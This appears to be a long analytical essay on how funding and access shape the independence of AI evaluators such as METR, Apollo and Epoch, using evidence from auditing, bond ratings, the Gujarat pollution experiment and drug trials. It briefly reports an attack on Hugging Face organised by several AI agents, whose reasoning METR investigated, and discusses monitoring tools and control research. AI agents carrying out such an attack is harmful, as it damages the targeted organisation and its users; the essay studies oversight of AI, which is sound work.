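Redwood Research, whose staff helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, shows how uneven donations can be. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter essay that cites Redwood's tax filings. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and its assets fell to $6.5 million, enough for a little over two more years at that rate. A charity may record a grant for several years' work as income in the year it is promised, so the filings don't show that a donor abandoned Redwood, let alone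 because of its findings.

### Evaluators with investors

In January 2026, Apollo decided that a nonprofit could not grow fast enough to meet demand and became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's first funding round (Apollo Research, 2026). Vals AI, which sells benchmarking, has raised $40 million from investors.

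Investors usually can't take back money they have already put in, so they have less power than a client to punish a single report, but they can influence the evaluator over time. They expect it to grow, and they eventually want to sell their shares, perhaps when a larger company buys it. If the evaluator needs another round of investment in two years, its managers will have to show that customers are signing up, which would be difficult if harsh reports had kept driving clients away.

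Apollo is also building tools that monitor AI agents as they write software. It plans to sell them first to the companies that are furthest ahead in developing or using such agents. Apollo evaluates some of those developers. A large sale to one of them would create much the same tie as the grants and investments that Apollo refuses. Apollo could also end up judging safeguards that include its own product.

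Apollo has tried to limit these pressures. It keeps its product team separate from research, and donors still support its governance work and some of its research. It also reserves one of its three board seats for a director independent of both Apollo and its funders, and would reserve a second if the board grew to six. These directors may put the company's mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about AI. Independent directors would hold a third of the seats at either size, so they could object to a decision but not win a vote by themselves.

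Epoch AI is funded by donations, paid consulting and some investments. According to its *Support Us* page, it charges at least as much as industry consultants and spends its profits mainly on public research. It now promises to disclose any sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry. Epoch keeps part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares within a diversified portfolio. The diversification gives it little reason to favour a particular company, but a finding that slowed AI development as a whole could lower the value of those shares.

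### Donors with ties to AI companies

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies may still take money from their investors. In 2021, Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. All three are also important donors to AI safety research.

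| Donor | Tie to an AI company | Evaluators that have received money |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Led Anthropic's 2021 funding round | SaferAI; METR, on the recommendation of a fund he backs |
| Dustin Moskovitz, through Coefficient Giving | Invested in Anthropic in 2021 | Apollo, Redwood, and METR's parent organisation in 2022 |
| Eric Schmidt, through Schmidt Sciences | Invested in Anthropic in 2021 | METR |

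A donor who invested in 2021 may not hold the same stake today, and two of these donors give through organisations whose staff choose the grants. METR's published rule doesn't exclude these donors, because it covers AI companies and their employees but not their investors. METR replied to David Sacks and other critics that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This is accurate but doesn't fully answer the critics' concern about METR's links to Anthropic's investors.

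#### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving has the closest personal ties to AI companies. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. The grant-maker has disclosed such ties for years. When it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it announced that Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and that he was engaged to Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI at the time.

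Disclosure lets readers judge the tie for themselves, but it doesn't give evaluators another donor to turn to. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient Giving's share of all tracked funding for AI safety research at 30% to 40%. The essay's figures need some caution, because it gives $336 million first as the organisation's spending on AI safety since 2017 and later as its spending on all causes since 2011, which is far too low for all causes. The essay found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced any grant.

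Coefficient Giving has acknowledged this concentration of funding and publicly appealed for more funders to enter the field. One of its staff also answered doubts about its independence with a list of employees and grantees who had publicly criticised frontier AI companies. The list shows that people who take its money can still speak out, but it can't show how often grantees hold back, because it was a convenience sample. Readers also soon found that it included journalists the organisation had never funded.

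#### Would these donors want lenient findings?

A donor who owns shares in Anthropic and funds an evaluator that reviews it might prefer a favourable report because it would protect his investment. But he may have invested because he thought Anthropic was safer than its competitors, in which case he would want to know if he was wrong.

SaferAI scores companies on how they manage risk. Its main funder is Tallinn, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Anthropic consistently comes first in SaferAI's ratings, but SaferAI has cut its score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The cuts are evidence against simple favouritism, but the ranking could reflect either favouritism or better safety practices. To find out which, researchers could ask people with no such ties to score the same companies on the same evidence.

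Donors may even push evaluators towards alarm. Many give to this field because they believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, so an evaluator that kept finding low risks might have trouble persuading them to keep funding it. Its staff would have a reason to stress bad news, just as a company's consultant has a reason to soften it. METR's donors evidently tolerate some reassuring conclusions, since METR agreed in 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's models was low.

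Much more money with such ties may be coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimated at up to $37.8 billion. METR would have to refuse a direct gift from any of them, but it is less clear what would happen if a co-founder gave $100 million to a pooled fund without instructions and the fund's managers then chose METR. The managers would be free to decide, but they would know whose money they were spending and might hope for more.

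### Public money

Government institutes don't need fees or donations, and their staff keep their salaries if an AI company dislikes a report. The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of public money. It also supports evaluators outside government. It has donated to METR and once hired Apollo Research to develop tests for deception by AI models.

The institute's grants direct public money to people with skills it may lack, but they also make those people's assessments less independent of its own. If the institute and METR reach the same verdict on a model, readers may count this as two independent opinions. An evaluator that hopes for another grant may be reluctant to contradict the institute in public, even if nobody there would mind.

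METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. The office enforces EU rules on the companies that invite METR to evaluate their models. Unlike those companies, the office has no commercial reason to want a good result, but the companies may be more guarded with an evaluator that also works for their regulator.

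#### Political pressure

Governments can change what a public evaluator looks for without altering its budget. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented that change as a relief for innovators. Both decisions affected which questions the staff would study, though neither shows that officials changed a finding.

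Governments also want investment from the companies their institutes test. The British department that runs the AI Security Institute signed cooperation agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, hoping to use AI in public services and strengthen the economy. A minister who has just welcomed a company's new office has some reason not to want a report that its model is unsafe. Ministers can also have reason to want a critical report if the government is in dispute with a company, or if the company is foreign. Evaluators in the civil service are therefore more exposed to pressure from their own ministers than from companies.

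Companies also contribute to research funding through the institute. In July 2025, it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Its backers included Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, and OpenAI joined later. The fund supports outside researchers and doesn't pay for the institute's tests of the companies' models, so it creates a weaker tie than a testing fee would. Still, officials who want a company to contribute again have another reason to avoid conflict with it.

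Even an institute with a secure budget can lack what it needs for its tests. The UK institute could not properly check whether OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

### Who can stop the money?

An evaluator is safer from pressure if its funder can't act quickly, has little stake in the verdict and is easy to replace. Contract terms are mostly private, so some of the timings below are estimates based on how such funding usually works.

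| Source of money | Example | Who can withdraw it | How quickly | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee from the company under review | Anthropic's payments to Accenture | The company's managers | At the end of an assignment, or sooner if the contract allows | An unwelcome report, cost, or a cheaper or friendlier evaluator |
| Product sales to AI companies | Apollo's planned monitoring tools | Each customer | When a subscription ends | A better product, or anger about an evaluation |
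| Grant from one large foundation | Open Philanthropy's support for Apollo | The foundation's staff or its main donor | When the grant ends, often within two years | New priorities, doubts about quality, or a fall in the donor's wealth |
| Donations from many sources | METR | Each donor separately | Gradually, unless donors follow the same adviser | Loss of trust, or a more urgent cause |
| Investment | Vals AI and Apollo | Investors, by refusing to put in more | At the next funding round | Slow growth, or a better return from selling the company |
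| Government budget | UK AI Security Institute | Ministers and Parliament | Usually at the next budget, though ministers can change priorities sooner | An election, spending cuts, or a wish to attract AI companies |
| Government contract | METR's work for the European AI Office | The agency | When the contract ends | A change in policy, or enough expertise among its own staff |

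## Does payment by the company under review soften the findings?

A company that chooses and pays its evaluator can replace it with a more lenient one after a harsh report. The evaluator may therefore lose income by being honest, but it may lose more if it hides a problem that is later discovered. Economists have studied this choice mainly in financial auditing, where companies have long paid the firms that check their accounts.

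### When softening a report pays

Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) defines audit quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting and reports it. Time and access mostly affect whether an evaluator discovers a problem, while payment by the client mostly affects whether she reports it. But an evaluator who would rather not find anything may also look less hard.

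DeAngelo traced the client's power over its auditor to the cost of learning the client's books. Simunic and Stein (1986) explain in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* that auditors competing for a new client bid less than the first year's work will cost them. They expect to recover the money in later years, when they know the books and the work costs less. If the client leaves early, the auditor loses those later profits.

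Giving in to the client is risky too, because other clients may leave if they find out. DeAngelo treated the profits from those other clients as a bond that the auditor forfeits if it cheats. She concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones, since they have more to lose.

A simple inequality captures both sides of the choice. An assessor gains by softening a report when

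*qV* > *dL*

*V* is the future profit the assessor expects from the client, and *q* is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing that profit. *d* is the chance that a suppressed finding comes out, and *L* is what the assessor would then lose.

For example, an evaluator that earns $2 million a year from an AI company, keeps 30% of it as profit and expects the work to last five years would have a *V* of $3 million. The table shows what honesty and softening would cost this evaluator on average if *L* is $10 million.

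| Situation | *q* | *d* | Cost of honesty (*qV*) | Cost of softening (*dL*) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company can easily switch evaluators | 0.5 | 0.1 | $1.5 million | $1 million | Softening |
| The company can hardly ever switch | 0.05 | 0.1 | $150,000 | $1 million | Honesty |
| Suppressed findings come out twice as often | 0.5 | 0.2 | $1.5 million | $2 million | Honesty |

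Starting from the first row, softening stops paying once *q* falls below a third or *d* rises above 15%.

DeAngelo's point about size is less reassuring in AI because there are so few frontier companies. If an evaluator with four clients worth $3 million each softened its findings for one, and the scandal drove away the other three, it would lose $9 million. At a 10% chance of discovery, its expected loss would be only $900,000, compared with $29.7 million for an accounting firm with a hundred such clients.

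Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much as they learn about a client. The inequality does not depend on that assumption, since any profitable client gives an auditor something to lose. But it does assume that people soften reports deliberately, after weighing the consequences, whereas many may do it without noticing.

Steven Salterio and Christopher Koch gave 144 experienced German auditors a case that contained errors and difficult judgement calls. Auditors examined the client's more aggressive accounting less closely when either the client or their own firm put pressure on them, according to Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma*. Newswise reports that auditors with a greater affinity for the client proposed smaller corrections. The researchers measured affinity rather than assigning it at random, so this finding is weaker evidence than the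 effect of pressure. No real fee depended on the auditors' answers, which suggests that a calculation about profit only partly explains their leniency.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of company-paid assessment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an environmental auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

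An audit firm could check the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost an estimated 40,000. Despite the safeguards, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

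Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The other 233 came under a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
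- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks of 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fund paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the unreformed group without warning the auditors. Duflo and her colleagues could therefore compare both groups' reports with independent measurements from the same places, which let them measure accuracy as well as strictness.

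| Readings within the legal limit | Plants chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Poor equipment does not easily explain the pattern of false readings. For dust in chimney gases, auditors hired by the plants reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. An auditor who wanted to avoid attention would have had good reason to invent a figure that narrowly passed.

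Even if better auditors joined the reformed system, that can't explain the whole result. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Across both years, firms working under both systems were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings with back-checks, the difference was in the same direction, but the sample was much smaller and the result could have been due to chance.

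#### Did honest audits reduce pollution?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary) lower at plants under the reform. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution.

This result is less secure than the one about false reports, because a few very dirty plants in the unreformed group accounted for much of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, just large enough to be statistically significant. They argued against capping because those plants had a history of violations and had given high readings before.

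The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Most of the reduction in pollution came from plants far above the limit, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over. Honest audits therefore seem to have reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

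#### Why the parts of the reform cannot be separated

Every plant in the reformed group received the same package, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of central payment. The researchers did not have enough plants to test each part separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone, and the inequality helps explain why.

Random assignment and central payment reduced *q*, since a plant could no longer replace an honest auditor. Back-checks raised *d*. The higher fee raised *L* by giving auditors more to lose if the regulator excluded them, and the accuracy bonus directly rewarded honesty. If the fund had paid more without checking the readings, auditors could have kept the money and gone on inventing figures. If the plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors win work, even with the fund paying them.

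There is some evidence about individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. The bonus is a plausible cause, but every auditor in the reformed group became eligible at the same time, so another change that year could have contributed. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that a recent back-check made audit firms more accurate at the unreformed plants.

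The Gujarat result is probably a better guide to the direction of the effect in AI than to its size. Auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and the auditors were inventing measurements. An AI evaluator is more likely to soften a report by choosing a milder word or leaving out a test that looked inconclusive, which would also be harder to catch. Back-checks in Gujarat measured the same chimney or outlet, typically ten days after the audit, but nobody has an instrument that shows whether a model would help someone cause a disaster.

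### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies once earned their money from investors, who wanted to know how safe a bond was. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used the four-year gap to study the effect of the change.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds, which controls for differences in the bonds themselves. While investors still paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The rise occurred only for bonds with larger expected fees or lower credit quality. S&P had the strongest reason to please the issuers of those bonds, so a general change in its methods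 is a less likely explanation.

Higher ratings can still be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. This may be because a company shares more private information with an agency it has hired. An agency that knows little about a sound company may give it a cautious rating, then raise the rating once it sees the accounts.

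AI companies might likewise give paid evaluators more access, so payment could make an assessment both deeper and less independent. But payment isn't necessary for good access, as METR's work at Anthropic shows.

More recent ratings provide further evidence that the amount of business at stake matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared an agency paid by issuers with an agency paid by investors that rated the same companies. The gap between the agencies' ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. Duflo and colleagues also cite John Griffin and Dragon Tang, who found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than a team closer to the business side. Both teams had the same employer and source of income, so separating analysts from clients may help even when the clients pay.

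Investors who pay for ratings also have a stake in the result. An investor who owns a bond wants its rating to rise, while one betting against it wants the rating to fall. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned toward their investor client's position. They leaned less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice a biased rating. The researchers called this evidence preliminary.

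### Drug and device studies

Companies that make drugs and medical devices pay for many of the studies that test them. In 2017, Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on the effects of this funding in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, written for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. Many of the papers compared large numbers of sponsored and unsponsored studies.

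Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independently funded studies had favourable conclusions, 67 of 100 sponsored ones would.

The sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on the usual measures of quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The bias, if there is one, may therefore enter before anybody collects data, when a company chooses a weak competitor for comparison or gives the competitor at too low a dose. A company can also leave a disappointing study unpublished. Or it may mainly sponsor studies of products it has good reason to expect to work, in which case some of the difference would reflect real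 success. Sponsors were not randomly assigned to studies, so the review can't separate these causes.

The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often. This looks more like softening, because the results are already known at that stage and only their interpretation is left to decide.

An AI company could influence an evaluation without asking anyone to change a finding. It could pay for tests that its model is likely to pass, compare the model with a more dangerous one, or end the work before the hardest tests. An honest evaluator could then write an accurate report that gives a misleading impression. Readers who check only whether the company edited the report would miss this.

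### State and federal bank supervisors

Many state-chartered American banks answer to both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining them at fixed intervals. Neither supervisor can therefore choose to visit only when a bank is in trouble. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used these rotations in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare how the two supervisors rated the same banks.

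Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal examination. More banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, which suggests that the federal supervisors were finding real problems and not just being stricter.

State supervisors generally rely on fees from the banks they oversee, and a bank can move to a federal charter if it dislikes its treatment. These fees may not explain why state supervisors were more lenient, because state and federal supervisors also differ in staff, budgets and concern for the local economy. Agarwal and his colleagues found that the two gave different weight to local economic conditions, and that differences in resources explained part of the gap in leniency. They found no support for explanations based on supervisors'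 self-interest, including the hope of a job at a bank. Their study strongly supports the claim that the choice of assessor affects the verdict, but it offers only weak evidence that the assessor's source of income matters.

### Does reputation keep paid auditors honest?

Several studies of large accounting firms have found no sign that dependence on a client makes auditors more lenient. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) examined American companies in financial difficulty. An auditor who seriously doubts that such a company will survive another year has to issue a "going-concern" warning, which clients dislike. If consulting fees made auditors lenient, those who earned more from consulting should have issued fewer warnings. The researchers found no significant link between the warnings and consulting fees, audit fees or total fees.

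In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) examined how much auditors depend on individual clients. They studied the five largest accounting firms office by office, because a client that hardly matters to the whole firm may be vital to the office that serves it. Measured by clients' sales, no client made up even 0.2% of a firm's business, but the average client made up about 8% of an office's.

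Auditors gave warnings to 224 of 2,439 companies that were losing money or running short of cash. Companies that mattered more to their auditor's office were more likely to get one. Auditors also gave these clients less freedom over some accounting estimates. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis concluded that auditors were protecting their reputations, since a scandal at a large client does more damage and leads to bigger lawsuits. They calculated that if General Motors' shares fell by 10% and its investors sued for the loss, the claim would exceed the annual revenue of any of the five audit firms.

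Francis sent the paper to the Securities and Exchange Commission in September 2000, when the agency was considering a ban on auditors consulting for their audit clients. He signed the letter as holder of a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms. That connection is a reason to look closely at the study's methods, but the reliability of its findings depends on the methods themselves.

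The main limitation of both studies is that every auditor took money from the company it audited, so the researchers could compare only larger fees with smaller ones. Reynolds and Francis explicitly assumed that auditors reported objectively on their smaller clients. If auditors were somewhat lenient with all their clients, neither study would have detected it. The Gujarat experiment found its effect by comparing company-paid auditors with auditors whom the plants neither chose nor paid.

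*Contagious Deregulation* studies auditors who suddenly needed clients more. American organisations that spend large federal grants must hire an auditor, but a reform at the end of 2014 exempted some smaller recipients. Auditors who had served those recipients lost between 1.6 and 1.9 clients on average. According to *Contagious Deregulation*, they then issued fewer negative reports on their remaining clients than similar, unaffected auditors did. The rules for the remaining clients had not changed, so competition for business is a likely reason. The auditors became less strict, and their reports would also have become less accurate unless the earlier negative reports had been mistaken.

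#### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Both sides of this argument can cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that Andersen earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen lost its clients and stopped auditing the following year.

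Andersen's collapse shows that the market can punish a bad auditor severely. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Gunther and Moore (2002), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, argued that market forces had a good record of disciplining ineffective auditors, and warned policymakers against restrictions that would needlessly make audits more expensive. But the prospect of losing the whole firm did not prevent Andersen's failure at Enron.

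One explanation is that the people who decide what to report may not bear most of the loss. A partner whose pay depends on one large client has a high *V*, while colleagues in other cities share *L*. An AI evaluator could have the same problem if it tied a manager's pay to how much one company spent.

#### Whose good opinion does an evaluator need?

Reputation encourages assessors to be honest only if the people who choose them value honesty. A listed company may want a respected auditor because investors will then trust its accounts. Gujarat's plants wanted to pass at a low price, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win work.

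An AI company that wants to convince a government or a large customer has some reason to hire a demanding evaluator, since approval from a lax one would not convince them. If the company only needs to say that someone outside has checked the model, a lax evaluator will do. Laws that require an annual audit without saying how good it must be could push companies towards hiring lax evaluators.

An AI evaluator is also less likely to be found out than a financial auditor. Bankruptcy quickly exposes false accounts, but a model that could cause a catastrophe may never do so, in which case the evaluator's error would remain hidden. Investors have often sued auditors, but it is much less clear who could sue an AI evaluator for calling a dangerous model safe. Both *d* and *L* are therefore probably lower in AI, at least for mistakes that don't lead to a public incident.

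The small number of evaluators may help, because each has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in a concentrated market have better reasons to do good work, but add that recent American history shows even a very concentrated market needs oversight to keep reporting reliable. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes the same unresolved question in credit ratings, where many observers doubt that the fear of penalties or a damaged reputation is enough.

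### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

FrontierMath, the set of mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI, is the best-known case of an AI company paying for an outside test of its own models. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's role late, partly because the contract, by Epoch's own account, required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could name it as a sponsor. Epoch asked for permission before launching the benchmark in November 2024 but did not receive it until shortly before the o3 announcement in December. Even then, Epoch did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them until after contributors and researchers had raised concerns.

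The contract only partly explains Epoch's failure to disclose the funding. It allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Some might have refused to help an AI company improve its models had they known who the sponsor was.

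#### The quality of the test

There is no public evidence that OpenAI's money made the problems easier or that the company trained o3 on them. OpenAI had promised not to train on them, but only verbally. When OpenAI announced o3's record score, Epoch was still preparing the 50 held-back problems, so it could not yet independently confirm the result. OpenAI was also to receive the text of these problems, but not the answers.

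The contract left Epoch free to test any model on the problems and publish the results. In April 2025, Epoch reported that the public version of o3 solved about 10% of them, compared with the roughly 25% that OpenAI had announced the previous December. Epoch was thus willing to publish a less flattering number than its sponsor's. The difference does not show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power, on a different set of problems.

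One such result can't establish that payment never softened Epoch's work, but the case offers little evidence that it did. The main problem was that OpenAI had obtained a say over when the public could learn about its role, which can mislead readers even if every score is correct.

#### The effect on trust

Epoch AI concedes in *What is Epoch?* that OpenAI's exclusive access still "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". A mathematician reading about a high score could not check for herself whether the model had solved the problems or seen them before, because Epoch kept most of the problems private to prevent other companies from training on them.

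Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems, still notes on its FrontierMath chart that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested. Epoch has promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access to them.

Epoch has continued to work with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two projects with the company in 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data. It also lists work for Google DeepMind and a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A grant of that size should make it easier for Epoch to refuse a company's conditions, though Epoch doesn't publish what OpenAI pays. Readers can now at least see the connection before they look at the scores.

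FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, and a low score would have embarrassed OpenAI but given it no reason to delay a model. A company would have more reason to pressure an evaluator whose safety report could stop a release. The case therefore shows more about how undisclosed payment damages trust than about how evaluators behave when a lot of money depends on their verdict.

### Comparing paid and unpaid AI evaluators

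It is unclear whether anyone has systematically compared the findings of paid and unpaid evaluators on the same AI models. Koivula and Tlaie argue that financial dependence on AI companies threatens assessors' objectivity, but the empirical work they cite is about financial auditing. Their argument is reasonable, given the results from Gujarat and the bond market, but it relies on an analogy with other fields.

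Published AI evaluations would be a poor basis for comparing paid and unpaid evaluators. METR takes no fees and Apollo normally charges, but they run different tests, see different material and often examine different models, so any difference in how often they report serious problems may not be due to payment. Companies may also keep some paid reports private. If they publish the favourable ones more often, paid evaluators will look lenient even if they are honest.

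A fair test would give two groups of evaluators the same access to the same system, in which the organisers had planted a known number of flaws. Researchers would assign the payment arrangement at random. In one group, the company would choose and pay the evaluators and decide whether to rehire them. In the other, a separate body would choose the evaluators and pay them the same amount. The test would need to include the possibility of rehiring because that is the pressure it is meant to study.

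An experiment that uses planted flaws to test whether company payment softens findings would need to be large. Suppose evaluators paid by the company fail to report 30% of the planted flaws and other evaluators fail to report 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 290 independent attempts in each group, or 580 in all. That is more than three times the number of outside evaluations that *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found in system cards, and those evaluations covered many different models and questions.

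## Can an evaluator that takes no money still depend on the company?

METR turns down fees from AI companies, so Anthropic can't threaten to stop paying it. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to study its unreleased models or question its researchers. Access dependence is an evaluator's reliance on a company for access to its models, data and staff, whether or not the company pays the evaluator.

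The inequality for paid assessors, *qV* > *dL*, also applies to an evaluator that takes no fee. Its *V* is everything it expects to learn and publish if the company keeps inviting it, rather than future profit. Suppose it hopes to do ten more investigations at a company, and a harsh passage would raise its chance of exclusion by five percentage points. Including the passage would lose it half an investigation on average. The evaluator might accept that loss to report a finding on which its whole conclusion rests, but not to use stronger wording.

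Refusing fees removes one selfish reason for an evaluator to be lenient, but she still has an unselfish one, because she needs access to the company to help prevent disasters. If that is all she cares about, she may value access more than a consultant does, since she has no other way to learn about the next incident. An evaluator may also still depend on companies for money indirectly. Donors probably support METR partly because companies give it access, so losing access could eventually reduce its donations.

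### How the need for access shaped two METR reports

METR took no payment for the Hugging Face inquiry, apart from free use of OpenAI's models. In a footnote to their report, the three investigators wrote that they had been aware the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. METR disclosed that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

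The footnote is unusually direct evidence that the incentive remains even without a fee, because it comes from the people who felt the pressure, and they had little to gain by admitting it. Readers can't tell from it which passages changed or by how much. A change of tone can make an incident seem less serious without changing any facts, so someone would have to compare the drafts to measure the effect.

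OpenAI also limited the evidence that readers could see. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI had them replace part of the name of the agent that organised much of the activity.

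METR described similar pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report* on four AI companies. Any company could leave the exercise silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR also set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. In some cases, it left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. METR attributed these choices partly to its need for good working relationships, and again stood by its conclusions.

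Letting companies withdraw without readers being told is a bigger problem than leaving out a weak and marginal claim, which is normal editing. Such withdrawals can make serious problems look rarer than they are, even if every published report is accurate. Suppose 20 of 100 assessments would reveal a serious problem, and companies withdraw from half of those 20. Readers would see 90 assessments, of which 10 (11%) revealed a serious problem, and would have no way to know that the true figure was 20%. There is no sign that a company withdrew from METR's exercise, but the option was designed so that readers would not find out.

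#### Blunt reports have not yet cost METR its access

METR published a critical review of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, and Anthropic still gave METR employee-like access five months later. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than three months after the Hugging Face report revealed how many agents took part in the attack.

Both cases suggest that *q* is low for METR, at least for the kind of criticism it has published so far. A company that wants to convince governments that its models are safe has reason to keep a critic those governments trust. METR is also hard to replace. A new evaluator with no reputation is in a much weaker position. Nobody outside the companies knows which evaluators they considered but didn't invite.

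### Negotiating the right to publish

In its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, METR was bound by confidentiality agreements and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody had formally expected the results to affect the models' release. METR later stressed that it had not audited either model, and described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. It made these points because some people had assumed that it was overseeing the companies.

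OpenAI's November 2025 rules still required outside assessors to get its approval for anything they published, partly so that it could check the facts. In the contract excerpts OpenAI released, confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and any work the assessor produced using them. An assessor who discovered a dangerous ability before a model's release therefore needed written permission to publish the finding. A check for accuracy also gives a company a chance to dispute a judgement it dislikes, since the two sides may disagree about what counts as an error.

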